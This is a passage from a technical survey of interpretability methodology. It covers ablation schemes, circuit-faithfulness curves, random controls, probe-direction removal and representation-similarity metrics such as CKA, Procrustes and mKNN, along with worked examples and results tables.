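The ambiguity had already affected published results. Conmy and colleagues (2023) tested three automatic circuit-finding methods on X-Proportion and found that none fully recovered the correct circuit. But the methods used resampled values, or approximations to them, while the circuit treated as correct was the one for zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to work on edges and compared all three with the circuit for resample ablation, all three recovered it perfectly.

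Neither circuit is wrong, because the two ablations test different things. Zero ablation tests which edges the model needs for the whole task, including tracking position, while resample ablation tests which edges carry the information that differs between inputs. Miller and colleagues draw the same distinction for IOI. They say zero ablation suits researchers who want to include the mechanism that decides to output a name, and mean ablation suits those who take that decision as given.

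Li and Janson call optimal ablation the unique answer to their question about the best performance possible without a component. This is compatible with the X-Proportion result because other researchers may ask different questions. Results from different schemes therefore belong on separate lines, since averaging them would mix answers to different questions.

### Faithfulness against circuit size

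To draw a curve of this kind, researchers proceed as follows.

1. They rank the model's components or edges by importance.
2. They keep the top-ranked share, say 1%, and ablate everything else under one scheme.
3. They measure faithfulness, then repeat with larger shares until they reach the full model.
4. They repeat the measurements under each of the other schemes.

Researchers should state whether all the lines use the same ranking. If the ranking is the same, any gap between the lines comes from how the researchers tested the circuit. If each scheme produced its own ranking, the gap may also reflect different circuits.

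The curve can reveal structure that a single score misses. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) plotted the reverse experiment, removing more and more heads from three language models. The task was induction, or continuing a repeated pattern, where the model should predict "B" after "A B … A". Xu first removed the heads whose attention best fitted this pattern, then gradually lowered the threshold for removal.

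- In OLMo 1B, removing two heads cut accuracy from 1.00% to 0.05%, and removing more made almost no further difference.
- In OLMoE 1B-7B, removing four heads cut accuracy from 4.80% to zero.
- In Pythia 1B, accuracy fell from 4.05% to 0.25% with three heads removed, 0.05% with six and zero with 11.

With one fixed threshold, Xu would have found circuits of three or four heads in all three models and missed how much further the Pythia circuit extends. However, the starting accuracies are very low. OLMo's 1.00% is 20 correct answers on 2,000 test sequences. Xu also used only zero ablation, so the curves compare circuit sizes but not ablation schemes.

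Each line needs an uncertainty band, and researchers should state what the band represents. A confidence interval for the average narrows as researchers add prompts, but the spread across individual prompts does not. When Miller and colleagues rescored the IOI circuit, the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points of faithfulness. A narrow interval around the average would hide that spread, so they recommend reporting the worst case as well.

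Each scheme also has its own floor, the score that remains when everything is ablated. The faithfulness formula that Mueller and colleagues use in MIB subtracts this floor, so every line runs from 0 with nothing kept to 1 for the full model. This makes the lines easier to compare but hides differences between floors, such as 33% and 0% in the sports task. Authors can fix this by printing the raw floor beside each line.

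### Reducing a curve to one score

MIB summarises each curve by its area. If $f(C_k)$ is the faithfulness of a circuit that keeps a share $k$ of the model, the benchmark's two scores are the integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) and the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD):

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \left|1 - f(C_k)\right|dk$$

A higher CPR is better, and a perfect CMD is 0. Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at ten circuit sizes from 0.1% to 100% and estimate the area by joining neighbouring points with straight lines. For comparison, randomly chosen circuits have a CMD of about 0.7.

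The two scores treat faithfulness above 1 differently. Suppose faithfulness is 0.8 over half the range and 1.2 over the other half. The CPR is then 1.0 because the shortfall and the excess cancel, while the CMD is 0.2 because it counts both as departures from the model.

Area scores also depend mostly on large circuits, because half the range lies between 50% and 100% of the model and only a hundredth lies below 1%. If faithfulness stays between 0 and 1, a method that finds a faithful circuit with 0.2% of the edges gains less than 0.01 in area over one that needs 1%. That difference in size could be decisive for a researcher who wants a circuit small enough to understand. The area is therefore useful for ranking methods but cannot replace the curve, which shows small circuits clearly if circuit size is plotted on a logarithmic axis.

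### Effect against intervention strength

Researchers can also hold the components fixed and vary how hard they intervene. With noise, the strength is the amplitude. With a replacement value $\tilde{a}$, they can move the activation $a$ only part of the way:

$$a_\alpha = a + \alpha(\tilde{a} - a), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

The same $\alpha$ produces a larger change under zero ablation than under mean ablation if zero is further from the original value than the mean is. Plots that compare schemes should therefore show the size of the change relative to the residual stream on the horizontal axis.

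In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) corrupted GPT-2 small's inputs by adding random noise to the token encodings, at nine amplitudes from 0.01 to 5, and searched for circuits at each amplitude. They measured how often a circuit's output differed from the full model's, and how much the circuits overlapped. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them.

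The standard deviation of the overlap was largest relative to its average at an amplitude of about 0.2. Agreement at that amplitude therefore depended most on which circuits the researchers compared, although average overlap was not necessarily lowest there. Researchers who tested only this amplitude would not have known that it was the least predictable setting.

Méloux and colleagues conclude that the circuit depends on the strength of the intervention, since small and large disturbances may travel through different components. They recommend reporting a sweep of strengths instead of a single setting. The value 0.2 should not serve as a warning threshold for other models, because their token encodings may have a different scale.

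### Curves that agree, cross or separate

The table below gives invented faithfulness scores, in percent, for three imaginary circuits. Assume an uncertainty of about 4 percentage points on each score.

| Circuit (invented) | Scheme | 1% of edges kept | 5% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Mean | 30 | 62 | 88 | 96 |
| A | Resample | 28 | 60 | 87 | 97 |
| B | Mean | 45 | 60 | 72 | 90 |
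| B | Resample | 15 | 50 | 85 | 96 |
| C | Mean | 40 | 75 | 92 | 98 |
| C | Zero | 2 | 8 | 30 | 70 |
| Random edges | Mean | 0 | 2 | 6 | 25 |

For circuit A, the lines for mean and resample ablation agree within the uncertainty at every size, so claims about the circuit do not depend on which of the two methods is used. Zero ablation could still give a different result.

For circuit B, the lines cross between 5% and 20%. B does better under mean ablation at the smaller size and under resample ablation at the larger one, so a claim about B has to name both the size and the scheme. One possible cause is spoofing, in which resampled values from the many omitted edges push a small circuit towards another prompt's answer.

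For circuit C, the lines stay far apart, probably because C depends on information that is the same on every prompt, which mean ablation preserves and zero ablation deletes. The researcher can check this by finding which extra edges raise the score under zero ablation and testing whether their values barely change between prompts. In X-Proportion, this check would identify the edge that carries position. Averaging the two scores for C at 20% would give 61%, a score that neither experiment produced.

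The control line shows that random edges reach 25% with half the edges but only 2% with 5% of the edges, so Circuit A's 96% at the larger size is less impressive than its 62% at the smaller. This control applies only to the mean-ablation lines. Random edges may do better or worse under resampling or zero ablation, so each scheme needs its own control.

### Random circuits as a control

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the comparison with random circuits into a statistical test. Let $F(M, C)$ measure how far circuit $C$ departs from model $M$, so that lower is better. For a candidate circuit $C^*$ and random circuits $C^r$, the null hypothesis is

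$$H_0:\; P\left(F(M, C^*) < F(M, C^r)\right) < q^*$$

If $q^*$ is 0.9, rejecting $H_0$ means the candidate is more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits. The difficulty of the test depends on how the researcher chooses to draw the random circuits.

Shi and colleagues also devised three stricter tests, which compare a circuit with an ideal.

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should each outperform the other on about half the prompts.
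- Independence: once the researchers remove the circuit, the performance of what remains should have no statistical relation to the full model's.
- Minimality: every edge should matter more than an irrelevant one. To estimate the effect of irrelevant edges, the researchers add random paths to the circuit and then remove an edge from them.

They applied these tests to six circuits, including two from compiled models.

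| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled models | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

No circuit from a trained model passed all three tests. Shi and colleagues still describe these circuits as far from random, so beating a random control is much easier than matching the ideal. For two of the circuits, removing 20% of the edges barely changed how well they approximated the model.

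The null hypothesis in each strict test is that the circuit has the ideal property, so a circuit passes when the test does not reject that hypothesis. A pass is more likely with a small dataset, so authors should report the number of prompts alongside it.

### Random heads from the same layers

Random edges from anywhere in a model can be a weak baseline, because some layers matter more than others. Xu instead removed the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers as the circuit.

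The control worked well in a 51-million-parameter model that Xu trained to retrieve a codeword from earlier in a text. Removing four first-layer heads cut accuracy from 84.3% to 15.1%, while removing four other heads from the same layer gave 84.7%. Removing all 16 heads in the layer gave 12.9%, so the first four accounted for nearly all of the layer's effect.

In the larger models, one random draw could be badly misleading. Xu repeated the control with eight more random seeds, each giving a different set of heads. The sets matched larger versions of the induction circuits.

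| Model | Accuracy with no ablation | Original random draw | Mean of eight further draws | Range of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 36.05% | 8.02% | 0.65–28.30% |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.90% | 1.12% | 0.75–1.95% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 6.55% | 6.73% | 3.85–15.60% |

In Pythia 1B, removing the original random set made the model about nine times as accurate. Xu ran three further experiments to explain this and found no consistent mechanism. The original set was extreme compared with the eight new draws, but the new draws also varied widely.

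Xu concludes that one draw of the random control is enough when the control's effect is small, and recommends at least five when it is large or has an unexpected sign. This rule is risky, since a small effect in one draw might also be luck. By the same rule, one of the paper's main results needs more draws. Removing the four-head circuit in OLMoE cut accuracy by 4.80 points, but removing one random set from the same layers cut it by 3.50. Plotting the control as a line with a band would show the number of draws and their spread.

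### Random changes of the same size

A random head may also be a poor match because its output is larger or smaller than that of the head under test. Kousar and Zia solved this by changing the same component by the same amount, but in a random direction. They applied the method to MambaVision, a family of image classifiers that combine attention with Mamba layers, which also move information between positions.

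Mean ablation of a block changes its output $x$ by $\Delta = \bar{x} - x$. For the control, which Kousar and Zia call a size-matched null, they shuffled the entries of $\Delta$ before adding it. The shuffled change has the same length and enters at the same place, but has lost its relation to what the block computed. They used ten shuffles per block and all 50,000 images in the standard ImageNet validation set, and defined the content effect as

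$$C = \text{accuracy under the shuffled change} - \text{accuracy under the real ablation}$$

A positive $C$ means that the real ablation hurts more than a random change of the same size.

In MambaVision-T, the smallest model, ablation and the shuffled change were almost equally harmful. Ablating the most damaging block lowered accuracy by 1.13 percentage points, which would usually make it the most important block in the model, while the shuffled change lowered accuracy by 1.29 points. Averaged over all 12 blocks, the content effect was −0.016 points, with a 90% interval from −0.044 to +0.016. Kousar and Zia had decided before the main runs to treat any effect within 0.10 points of zero as equivalent.

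A control that always matched the real ablation would be useless, so they ran the same test on two image classifiers that use only attention. They also scaled the content effects by the damage, because a block that costs 0.1 points cannot have a content effect of 1 point:

$$R = \frac{\text{typical content effect, less sampling noise}}{\text{typical damage}}$$

"Typical" here means the root mean square over a model's blocks, which stops positive and negative effects from cancelling. An $R$ of 0 means random changes reproduce all the damage.

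| Model | Average damage per block (points) | Largest content effect, either sign (points) | Blocks with a significant content effect | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MambaVision-T | 0.34 | 0.19 | 1 of 12 | 0.20 |
| Swin-T | 1.66 | 1.25 | 8 of 12 | 0.24 |
| DeiT-Small | 2.10 | 8.75 | 7 of 12 | 0.91 |

The test clearly can detect content. But the last column weakens any claim that MambaVision is unusual in this respect, because its $R$ is close to Swin-T's. MambaVision stands out because any single ablation does so little damage. The average over blocks can also be misleading. In Swin-T, positive and negative effects largely cancelled, giving an average of +0.07 points, so authors should report each block as well.

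Plotting damage against the size of the change shows that size explains much of the pattern in MambaVision-T. At its attention blocks, damage from shuffled changes rose almost perfectly in line with size. Some blocks were also more fragile than others. A change of about 0.19 times the size of the residual stream caused 0.58 points of damage at one attention block and 0.08 at one Mamba block.

Shuffling may be harsher than the real ablation because it can move large values into entries that are normally small. In the first layer of DeiT-Small, the shuffled change lowered performance by 10.1 points and the real one by 1.4. Kousar and Zia therefore ran a second control that kept every entry in place and flipped the signs of a random selection. This control led to the same conclusion in MambaVision-T.

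The content of MambaVision-T's attention blocks matters, but ablating one block at a time mostly fails to show it. Ablating all six blocks together lowered performance by 20.58 points, nearly seven times the sum of their separate effects. Shuffled changes to all six lowered it by 4.22 points, or by 7.81 when Kousar and Zia used the same shuffle throughout each stage of the network, so that the changes could reinforce one another as the real ones do. An ablation curve should therefore extend to groups of components to show these combined effects.

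### Why removing one probe direction is not enough

A similar problem affects ablations that target a piece of information instead of a component. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read some quantity from a model's activations. To test whether the model needs that quantity, they often remove the direction the probe uses:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{w})\,\hat{w}$$

where $\hat{w}$ is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1. If performance barely changes, they may conclude that the model does not use the information.

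*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that this conclusion does not follow, because the information is usually still there. Jiang trained a new probe on the activations after removing the direction. The new probe matched the old one's 100% accuracy in one transformer, and accuracy went from 98.7% to 98.8% in a Mamba model.

Suppose a layer stores the same value $y$ twice, as $(y, y)$, and a probe reads the first copy. Removing that copy leaves $(0, y)$, from which a new probe can read $y$ perfectly. The model's performance collapses if it also used the first copy, but doesn't change if it used the second. Either way, the researcher hasn't tested whether the model can manage without $y$.

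The alternative is to remove a direction, train a new probe, remove its direction too, and continue until no linear probe does better than chance. Jiang did this in small four-layer networks of five types, with a limit of 100 directions, and compared the damage with that from removing the same number of random directions. The measure was the share of above-chance accuracy that the model lost:

$$\text{relative drop} = \frac{\text{clean accuracy} - \text{ablated accuracy}}{\text{clean accuracy} - \text{chance}}$$

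Two of the tasks were tracking whether a string contains an odd number of ones and combining a series of permutations. On these, removing one direction had reduced performance by at most 4.9%, which made the information look irrelevant. Removing the full set showed that it was essential, reducing performance by between 78% and 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and network, while removing random directions reduced it by at most 3.9%.

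The tenth combination was a Mamba network on the odd-or-even task, where the drop averaged 46% but varied greatly between training runs. In one run, Jiang removed 23 directions. A new probe then performed close to chance, but the network still solved the task. Either the network did not need the information at that layer, or it held the information in a form that no linear probe can read.

A third task, tracking how deeply brackets are nested, shows why a plot should have the number of directions removed on its horizontal axis and a control line for random directions. In the transformer, removing 32 probe directions caused an 83% drop in performance, while removing 32 random ones caused a 4% drop. At 100 directions, the drops were 93% and 59%. The layer is only 128 numbers wide, so Jiang had removed most of it at that point, and much of the damage would have occurred whichever directions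 were removed. The evidence was therefore clearest at 32 directions, although the drop was larger at 100.

In larger pretrained models, Jiang usually reached the limit of 256 directions before the information was gone, and only four of 16 tests reached chance. Authors who use this method should therefore plot the accuracy of a newly trained probe alongside the model's performance to show how much information remained at each point.

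## Comparing circuits, features and representations with more than one metric

Ablation curves test one circuit at a time, so a claim that two models or two runs share a mechanism also needs a similarity score. Every similarity metric is sensitive to only some differences, so two metrics can lead to opposite conclusions about the same pair.

### Circuits

The simplest comparison is the Jaccard index, $J$, which divides the number of edges two circuits share by the number of distinct edges in both. Two circuits of 30 edges that share 20 have 40 distinct edges, so $J$ is 20/40, or 0.5. A difference in size limits the score. If a circuit of 30 edges lies inside one of 300, $J$ is only 0.1, so authors should state how many edges each circuit has. They should also say whether they counted edges or nodes, because two circuits can use the same heads and connect them differently.

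A transfer test compares what the circuits do. Researchers find circuit $C_1$ on one set of prompts and $C_2$ on another, then test $C_1$ on the second set with the rest of the model ablated. If $f_2$ is faithfulness on the second set, the transfer score is

$$T_{1 \to 2} = \frac{f_2(C_1)}{f_2(C_2)}$$

A value near 1 means that $C_1$ performs about as well on the second set as the circuit found there. Authors should report both directions, since a large circuit may work on a small circuit's set but not the reverse. The copying circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues found would score low on edge overlap but high on transfer. Both scores require circuits built from the same components, so neither applies directly to models with different architectures.

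### Features

Each SAE feature has a direction $d$ in activation space and a strength $z(x)$ on each input $x$. Researchers can compare two features by either:

$$\cos(d_i, d_j) = \frac{d_i \cdot d_j}{\lVert d_i\rVert\,\lVert d_j\rVert} \qquad\qquad r_{ij} = \mathrm{corr}_x\big(z_i(x),\, z_j(x)\big)$$

Cosine similarity between two feature directions ignores their lengths and needs no data, but both features must come from the same activation space. Two models trained from different random weights may store the same information along unrelated axes, and in that case a cosine between their features is meaningless. Correlation between activation strengths works across models because it only requires the same inputs. It ignores the directions of the features and the scale and offset of their strengths.

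Co-activation and direction similarity can disagree. In a collection of recipes, a feature for flour and a feature for ovens might be active in the same passages even though their directions are orthogonal. Two features with nearly parallel directions might never be active together if one responds in computer code and the other in ordinary prose.

Researchers who compare whole sets of features also need a rule for matching individual features. Li and colleagues (2015) matched single neurons by correlation, both one to one and many to one, according to *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022). If one SAE has a single feature for weekdays and another has five, one-to-one matching leaves four of the five unmatched.

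### Representations

Researchers compare representations using all the activations at a layer. Let $X$ be a table of these activations, with one row per input and one column per neuron, and let $Y$ be the table for the same inputs in another layer or model. Researchers first centre both tables by subtracting each column's mean.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) became popular after Kornblith and colleagues proposed it for neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). The linear version is

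$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score is high when pairs of inputs with a large inner product in one table also have a large one in the other.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a direction in each table such that the inputs' positions along the two directions correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds further pairs, each uncorrelated with those already found. The score is the average of the correlations $\rho_1, \dots, \rho_r$. Of its variants, SVCCA first discards low-variance directions, and PWCCA gives more weight to the correlations that account for more of the original activations.

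The orthogonal Procrustes distance rotates or reflects one table to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining gap:

$$d^2 = \lVert X\rVert_F^2 + \lVert Y\rVert_F^2 - 2\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_*$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the sum of the singular values, which measure a matrix's strength along its main directions. If researchers first scale both tables to length 1, $d^2$ ranges from 0 (a perfect fit) to 2.

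Representational similarity analysis (RSA) came from neuroscience. Researchers measure the distance between every pair of inputs in each of two tables, then compute the rank correlation between the two lists of distances.

The mutual nearest-neighbour score (mKNN) uses only the $k$ nearest neighbours of each input. If $N_X(i)$ and $N_Y(i)$ are the neighbours of input $i$ in the two tables, then

$$\mathrm{mKNN}_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)|}{k}$$

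*Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (Soares, Gawade and colleagues, 2026) proposes the triplet similarity index (TSI), the share of triplets (A, B, C) for which the same item, B or C, is closer to A in both representations. If no distances are tied, TSI is 1 exactly when mutual $k$-nearest-neighbour overlap (mKNN) is 1 at every $k$ from 1 to $n-2$, where $n$ is the number of items.

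### What each metric ignores

| Metric | Rotation | Uniform scaling | Any invertible linear map | Other changes it ignores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Ignores | Ignores | Responds | None of note |
| CCA | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores | None of note |
| Procrustes | Ignores | Ignores only after rescaling to length 1 | Responds | None of note |
| RSA, Euclidean distances | Ignores | Ignores | Responds | Any that keep the order of all distances |
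| TSI | Ignores | Ignores | Responds | Any that keep the order of distances from each input |
| mKNN | Ignores | Ignores | Responds | Any that keep each input's $k$ nearest neighbours |

A rotation mixes neurons together, so none of these metrics can support a claim that two models contain the same individual neurons. That claim requires matching neurons or features one by one.

Invertible linear maps don't change CCA scores, so researchers need many more inputs than neurons to use CCA. When a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, a linear map can generally move the inputs into any arrangement, and a metric unaffected by such maps gives every pair of representations the same score.

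Neighbour scores discard more information than CKA. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows this by ordering metrics by the information they use. The distances between inputs determine how those distances rank, and the ranking determines each input's neighbours, but not the reverse. Stretching large distances more than small ones can therefore lower CKA without changing any neighbours. Two representations with identical distances have identical neighbours, but if the distances are only nearly identical, the neighbours can differ.

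### A worked example

Suppose two models represent eight inputs with two numbers each. In both models, the first number is −10 for inputs 1 to 4 and +10 for inputs 5 to 8. The second number differs:

| Inputs | 1 and 5 | 2 and 6 | 3 and 7 | 4 and 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Model B | −2 | 1 | −1 | 2 |

In model A, inputs 1 and 2 are each other's nearest neighbours, as are inputs 3 and 4. In model B, input 1 pairs with 3 and input 2 with 4. The pairings change in the same way in the other group, so no input has the same nearest neighbour in both models.

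CKA barely registers this. The first number contributes 800 to $X^\top Y$ and the second only 12, while the matching entries of $X^\top X$ and $Y^\top Y$ are 800 and 20. The score is

$$\frac{800^2 + 12^2}{800^2 + 20^2} = 0.9996$$

| Metric | Score for models A and B |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.9996 |
| Procrustes $d^2$, on the scale from 0 to 2 | 0.02 |
| RSA | 0.84 |
| TSI | 0.81 |
| Mean CCA | 0.80 |
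| mKNN, $k=1$ | 0 |
| mKNN, $k=2$ | 0.75 |
| mKNN, $k=3$ | 1 |

CCA detects the change because it weights both directions equally, whatever their variance. Changing only $k$ moves mKNN from 0 to 1. With $k = 3$, mKNN measures only whether the inputs fall into the same two groups.

Outliers can produce the opposite disagreement. Copy model A exactly, then move input 4 further and further to the left. Davari and colleagues proved what happens to linear CKA between an original and a copy in which one point $\hat{x}$ has moved very far. In terms of the $n$ original points, the limit is

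$$\mathrm{CKA} \to \frac{1}{n-1}\cdot\frac{\lVert\hat{x}\rVert^2}{\text{mean of }\lVert x\rVert^2}\cdot\sqrt{D}$$

$D$ is an effective number of dimensions. It is 1.05 here because nearly all the variance lies along one direction. The limit is $\frac{1}{7} \times \frac{104}{102.5} \times \sqrt{1.05}$, or 0.15. Seven of the eight inputs have not moved, and seven of the eight keep their nearest neighbour, so mKNN with $k=1$ is 0.88.

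With 10,000 inputs, the leading factor falls to about 1/10,000. The rank-based index limits the effect of outliers. Soares and colleagues prove that in a large dataset with 2% outliers, the TSI differs from its value on the clean points by at most $1 - 0.98^3$, or about 0.06.

### Tests of the metrics themselves

To test a similarity metric, researchers need pairs of representations for which they have some independent evidence of how similar they are. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, used behaviour as the standard, so a good metric should respond to changes that affect what a model can do and not to other changes.

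The first test used BERT, a language model from 2018. A layer should differ less from the same layer in a copy retrained with another random seed than from one several layers away in its own network. PWCCA failed this test, placing layer 7 further from layer 7 of a retrained copy than from any other layer of its own network. CKA separated the layers better.

Next they deleted directions from BERT's last layer, starting with those of lowest variance. They counted a change as detectable once the metric's distance exceeded its distance between two models trained from different seeds.

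| Metric | Directions deleted before detection | Probe accuracy by then, from 80% |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | About 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | About 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

The probe was a classifier of positive and negative film reviews, with chance at 50%. Most of the usable information had gone before CKA registered a change larger than ordinary seed noise. The algebra explains why. If two representations have the same main directions, with singular values $a_i$ and $b_i$, the two metrics reduce to

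$$d^2 = \sum_i (a_i - b_i)^2 \qquad\qquad \mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_i a_i^2 b_i^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^4 \,\sum_i b_i^4}}$$

In CKA, a direction ten times as strong in both models contributes 10,000 times as much.

The full benchmark had 30,480 examples. For each set of models, Ding and colleagues computed the rank correlation between distance from a reference model and difference in behaviour. These are the results for language models, leaving out a second probe in the first row that gave a similar ordering:

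| What varied | Behaviour | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining seed, layer | Probe on film reviews | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Pretraining seed, deleted directions | Probe on film reviews | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Accuracy on sentences that defeat a word-overlap shortcut | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| Both seeds | Accuracy on antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
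| Both seeds | Accuracy on numerical reasoning | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |

Procrustes always performed close to the best metric, but no metric tracked the last two behaviours well. A high similarity score therefore does not guarantee that two models will behave alike on unfamiliar inputs.

A year later, Davari and colleagues showed that CKA can be manipulated. Their optimisation procedure raised or lowered CKA while leaving the networks' behaviour almost unchanged. This is possible because a shift in a layer's output changes CKA but doesn't affect a later layer whose weights are at right angles to the shift. The paper also cites misleading CKA scores that arose without manipulation. Researchers had found blocks of very similar late layers in large image models, and Nguyen and colleagues (2022) later traced the high scores to a few dominant data points.

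The broadest evaluation is *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), which benchmarks 24 metrics on 14 architectures and seven datasets of text, images and graphs. Two of its six tests compare similarity scores with differences in the models' predictions. In the other four, the researchers designed the comparison so that they knew the right answer in advance. For example, they trained groups of five models, with a different amount of label randomness for each group, and checked whether each metric rated models in the same group as more alike than models from different groups.

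The table gives some results for BERT and for ResNet-18, an image classifier. In the label and shortcut tests, a score of 1 means the measure separates the groups perfectly. In the layer test, it means that similarity always falls as layers get further apart. "Neighbour Jaccard" is the Jaccard index of nearest-neighbour sets, which is closely related to mKNN.

| Metric | Random labels, BERT | Random labels, ResNet | Shortcuts, BERT | Layers, BERT | Layers, ResNet |
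|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| PWCCA | 0.27 | 0.81 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| Procrustes, rescaled | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.55 |
| Procrustes, not rescaled | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| Neighbour Jaccard | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.55 |

Across all tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and 11th for graphs. Rescaling the tables before computing the Procrustes distance moved one result from 0.86 to 0.49, so authors should report preprocessing as part of the metric. Klabunde and colleagues recommend CKA or a related measure called distance correlation for language models. Their advice is based on tests of classifiers' final hidden layers, so it may not apply to the middle layers that interpretability researchers usually study. *From Layers to Networks* (2026) uses the same tests to evaluate a new comparison method.

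### CircuitSteer: the same result scored two ways

*CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) shows that the choice of metric can change the conclusion. Its method uses steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding vectors to its activations. It builds these vectors from circuits of SAE features.

1. They link two features in neighbouring SAE layers if both are active on a prompt and the cosine of their directions exceeds 0.10.
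2. They keep up to 30 links that appear more often on prompts showing the target behaviour than on contrasting prompts.
3. At each layer, they average the directions of the features that remain to get a steering vector.

A stability check in Gemma-2-2B compared the results from two draws of the example prompts, each made with a different random seed. The check covered toxic text and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever view the user expresses.

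| Measure | Toxicity | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index of edges | 0.765 | 0.579 |
| Jaccard index of features | 0.861 | 0.622 |
| Cosine of steering vectors | 0.898 | 0.969 |
| Reduction in the behaviour | 0.175 ± 0.011 | 0.073 ± 0.003 |

The toxicity result looks more stable than the sycophancy result by edge overlap, but less stable by vector cosine. A paper that reported only the cosines could call both circuits highly reproducible, even though the sycophancy circuit's edges changed substantially.

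Saadatinia and colleagues attribute the gap to averaging. Suppose a layer has ten features in each of two runs, seven of them shared, so the Jaccard index is 7/13, or 0.54. If all the feature directions are at right angles, the averages of each run's features have a cosine of 0.70. If every pair of different features instead has a cosine of 0.3, the cosine between the averages is 0.94, because averaging keeps what the features share and loses what distinguishes them.

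In a related experiment, Saadatinia and colleagues replaced the contrasting prompts for sycophancy with Wikipedia text. The new circuit shared no edges with the original and the steering had no effect, but the vectors still had a cosine of 0.33. A cosine of 0.97 is far above that, but readers should compare it with a baseline like this one rather than with zero.

The stability figures also come from only two draws, so there is one comparison per behaviour. For sycophancy, random resplits of the prompts had an average edge overlap of just 0.22 and a vector cosine of 0.77 with the results from the paper's original split. The evidence that resampling preserves the steering effect is stronger than the evidence that it recovers the same circuit.

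### Choosing two metrics

The second metric should respond to a change that the first one ignores. Metrics with different names can be equivalent. On centred data, linear CKA is identical to an older statistic called the RV coefficient. In Klabunde and colleagues' detailed results, Procrustes with rescaling and the angular shape metric have the same score in every column, because each is a fixed function of the other.

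Two different metrics can also measure largely the same thing. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) compares representations by their minimum spanning trees, the shortest sets of links that connect all the inputs. Every such tree includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. Shi, Han and colleagues found that these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the tree links shared by the vision and language models they studied. Reporting tree overlap alongside mKNN with $k=1$ would therefore add little information.

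*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) sorts metrics into spectral (including CKA and CCA), geometric (including RSA and Procrustes) and neighbourhood (including mKNN) families. Klabunde and colleagues instead group CKA with RSA. Under either scheme, pairing CKA or Procrustes with a neighbourhood score combines metrics from different families. The table extends the same idea to circuits and features.

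| Objects | First metric | Second metric | Likely meaning if only the first is high | Likely meaning if only the second is high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits | Jaccard index of edges | Transfer in both directions | A few missing edges are essential | Different edges do the same job |
| Features | Cosine of directions | Correlation of activations | Similar directions respond to different inputs | Two separate features occur together, or one concept has two directions |
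| Representations | CKA or Procrustes | mKNN | Broad layout agrees, fine detail does not | Outliers or stretched distances hide local agreement |

Authors should name both metrics before they see any scores, together with every setting that could change the scores: the value of $k$, the kernel, the preprocessing, the layers, the rule for matching features and the number of inputs. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) used 10,000 images for linear CKA and 30,000 for a version of CKA that emphasises close neighbours, but scores from the second still varied slightly more from sample to sample. Chance scores also depend on sample size, and they differ so much between metrics that authors should not average the two raw scores or compare their sizes.

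### Do more metrics make it easier to cheat?

One objection to using several metrics is that each one adds another chance of getting a favourable result by chance. If each metric has a 5% chance of a false positive and the errors are independent, a researcher who tries all 24 metrics in ReSi and reports the best has a 71% chance of getting at least one false positive. With two metrics, the chance is about 10%.

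Those figures apply when success on either metric is enough to support the claim. If the claim requires success on both, the chance of a false positive is at most 5%, and it is 0.25% if the errors are independent. A rule that requires only one metric lets the researcher choose it from all 24 after seeing the results, so it offers less protection than a rule that requires two metrics named in advance.

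Requiring high scores on both mKNN and CKA can miss partial similarity, because two representations can be alike in one respect and not in another. Authors can avoid this by stating beforehand which narrower claim each metric would support. If mKNN is high and CKA is low, they may say that the models agree on which inputs are close, but not that the models share a geometry. Reporting both scores lets readers check that the wording matches the results.

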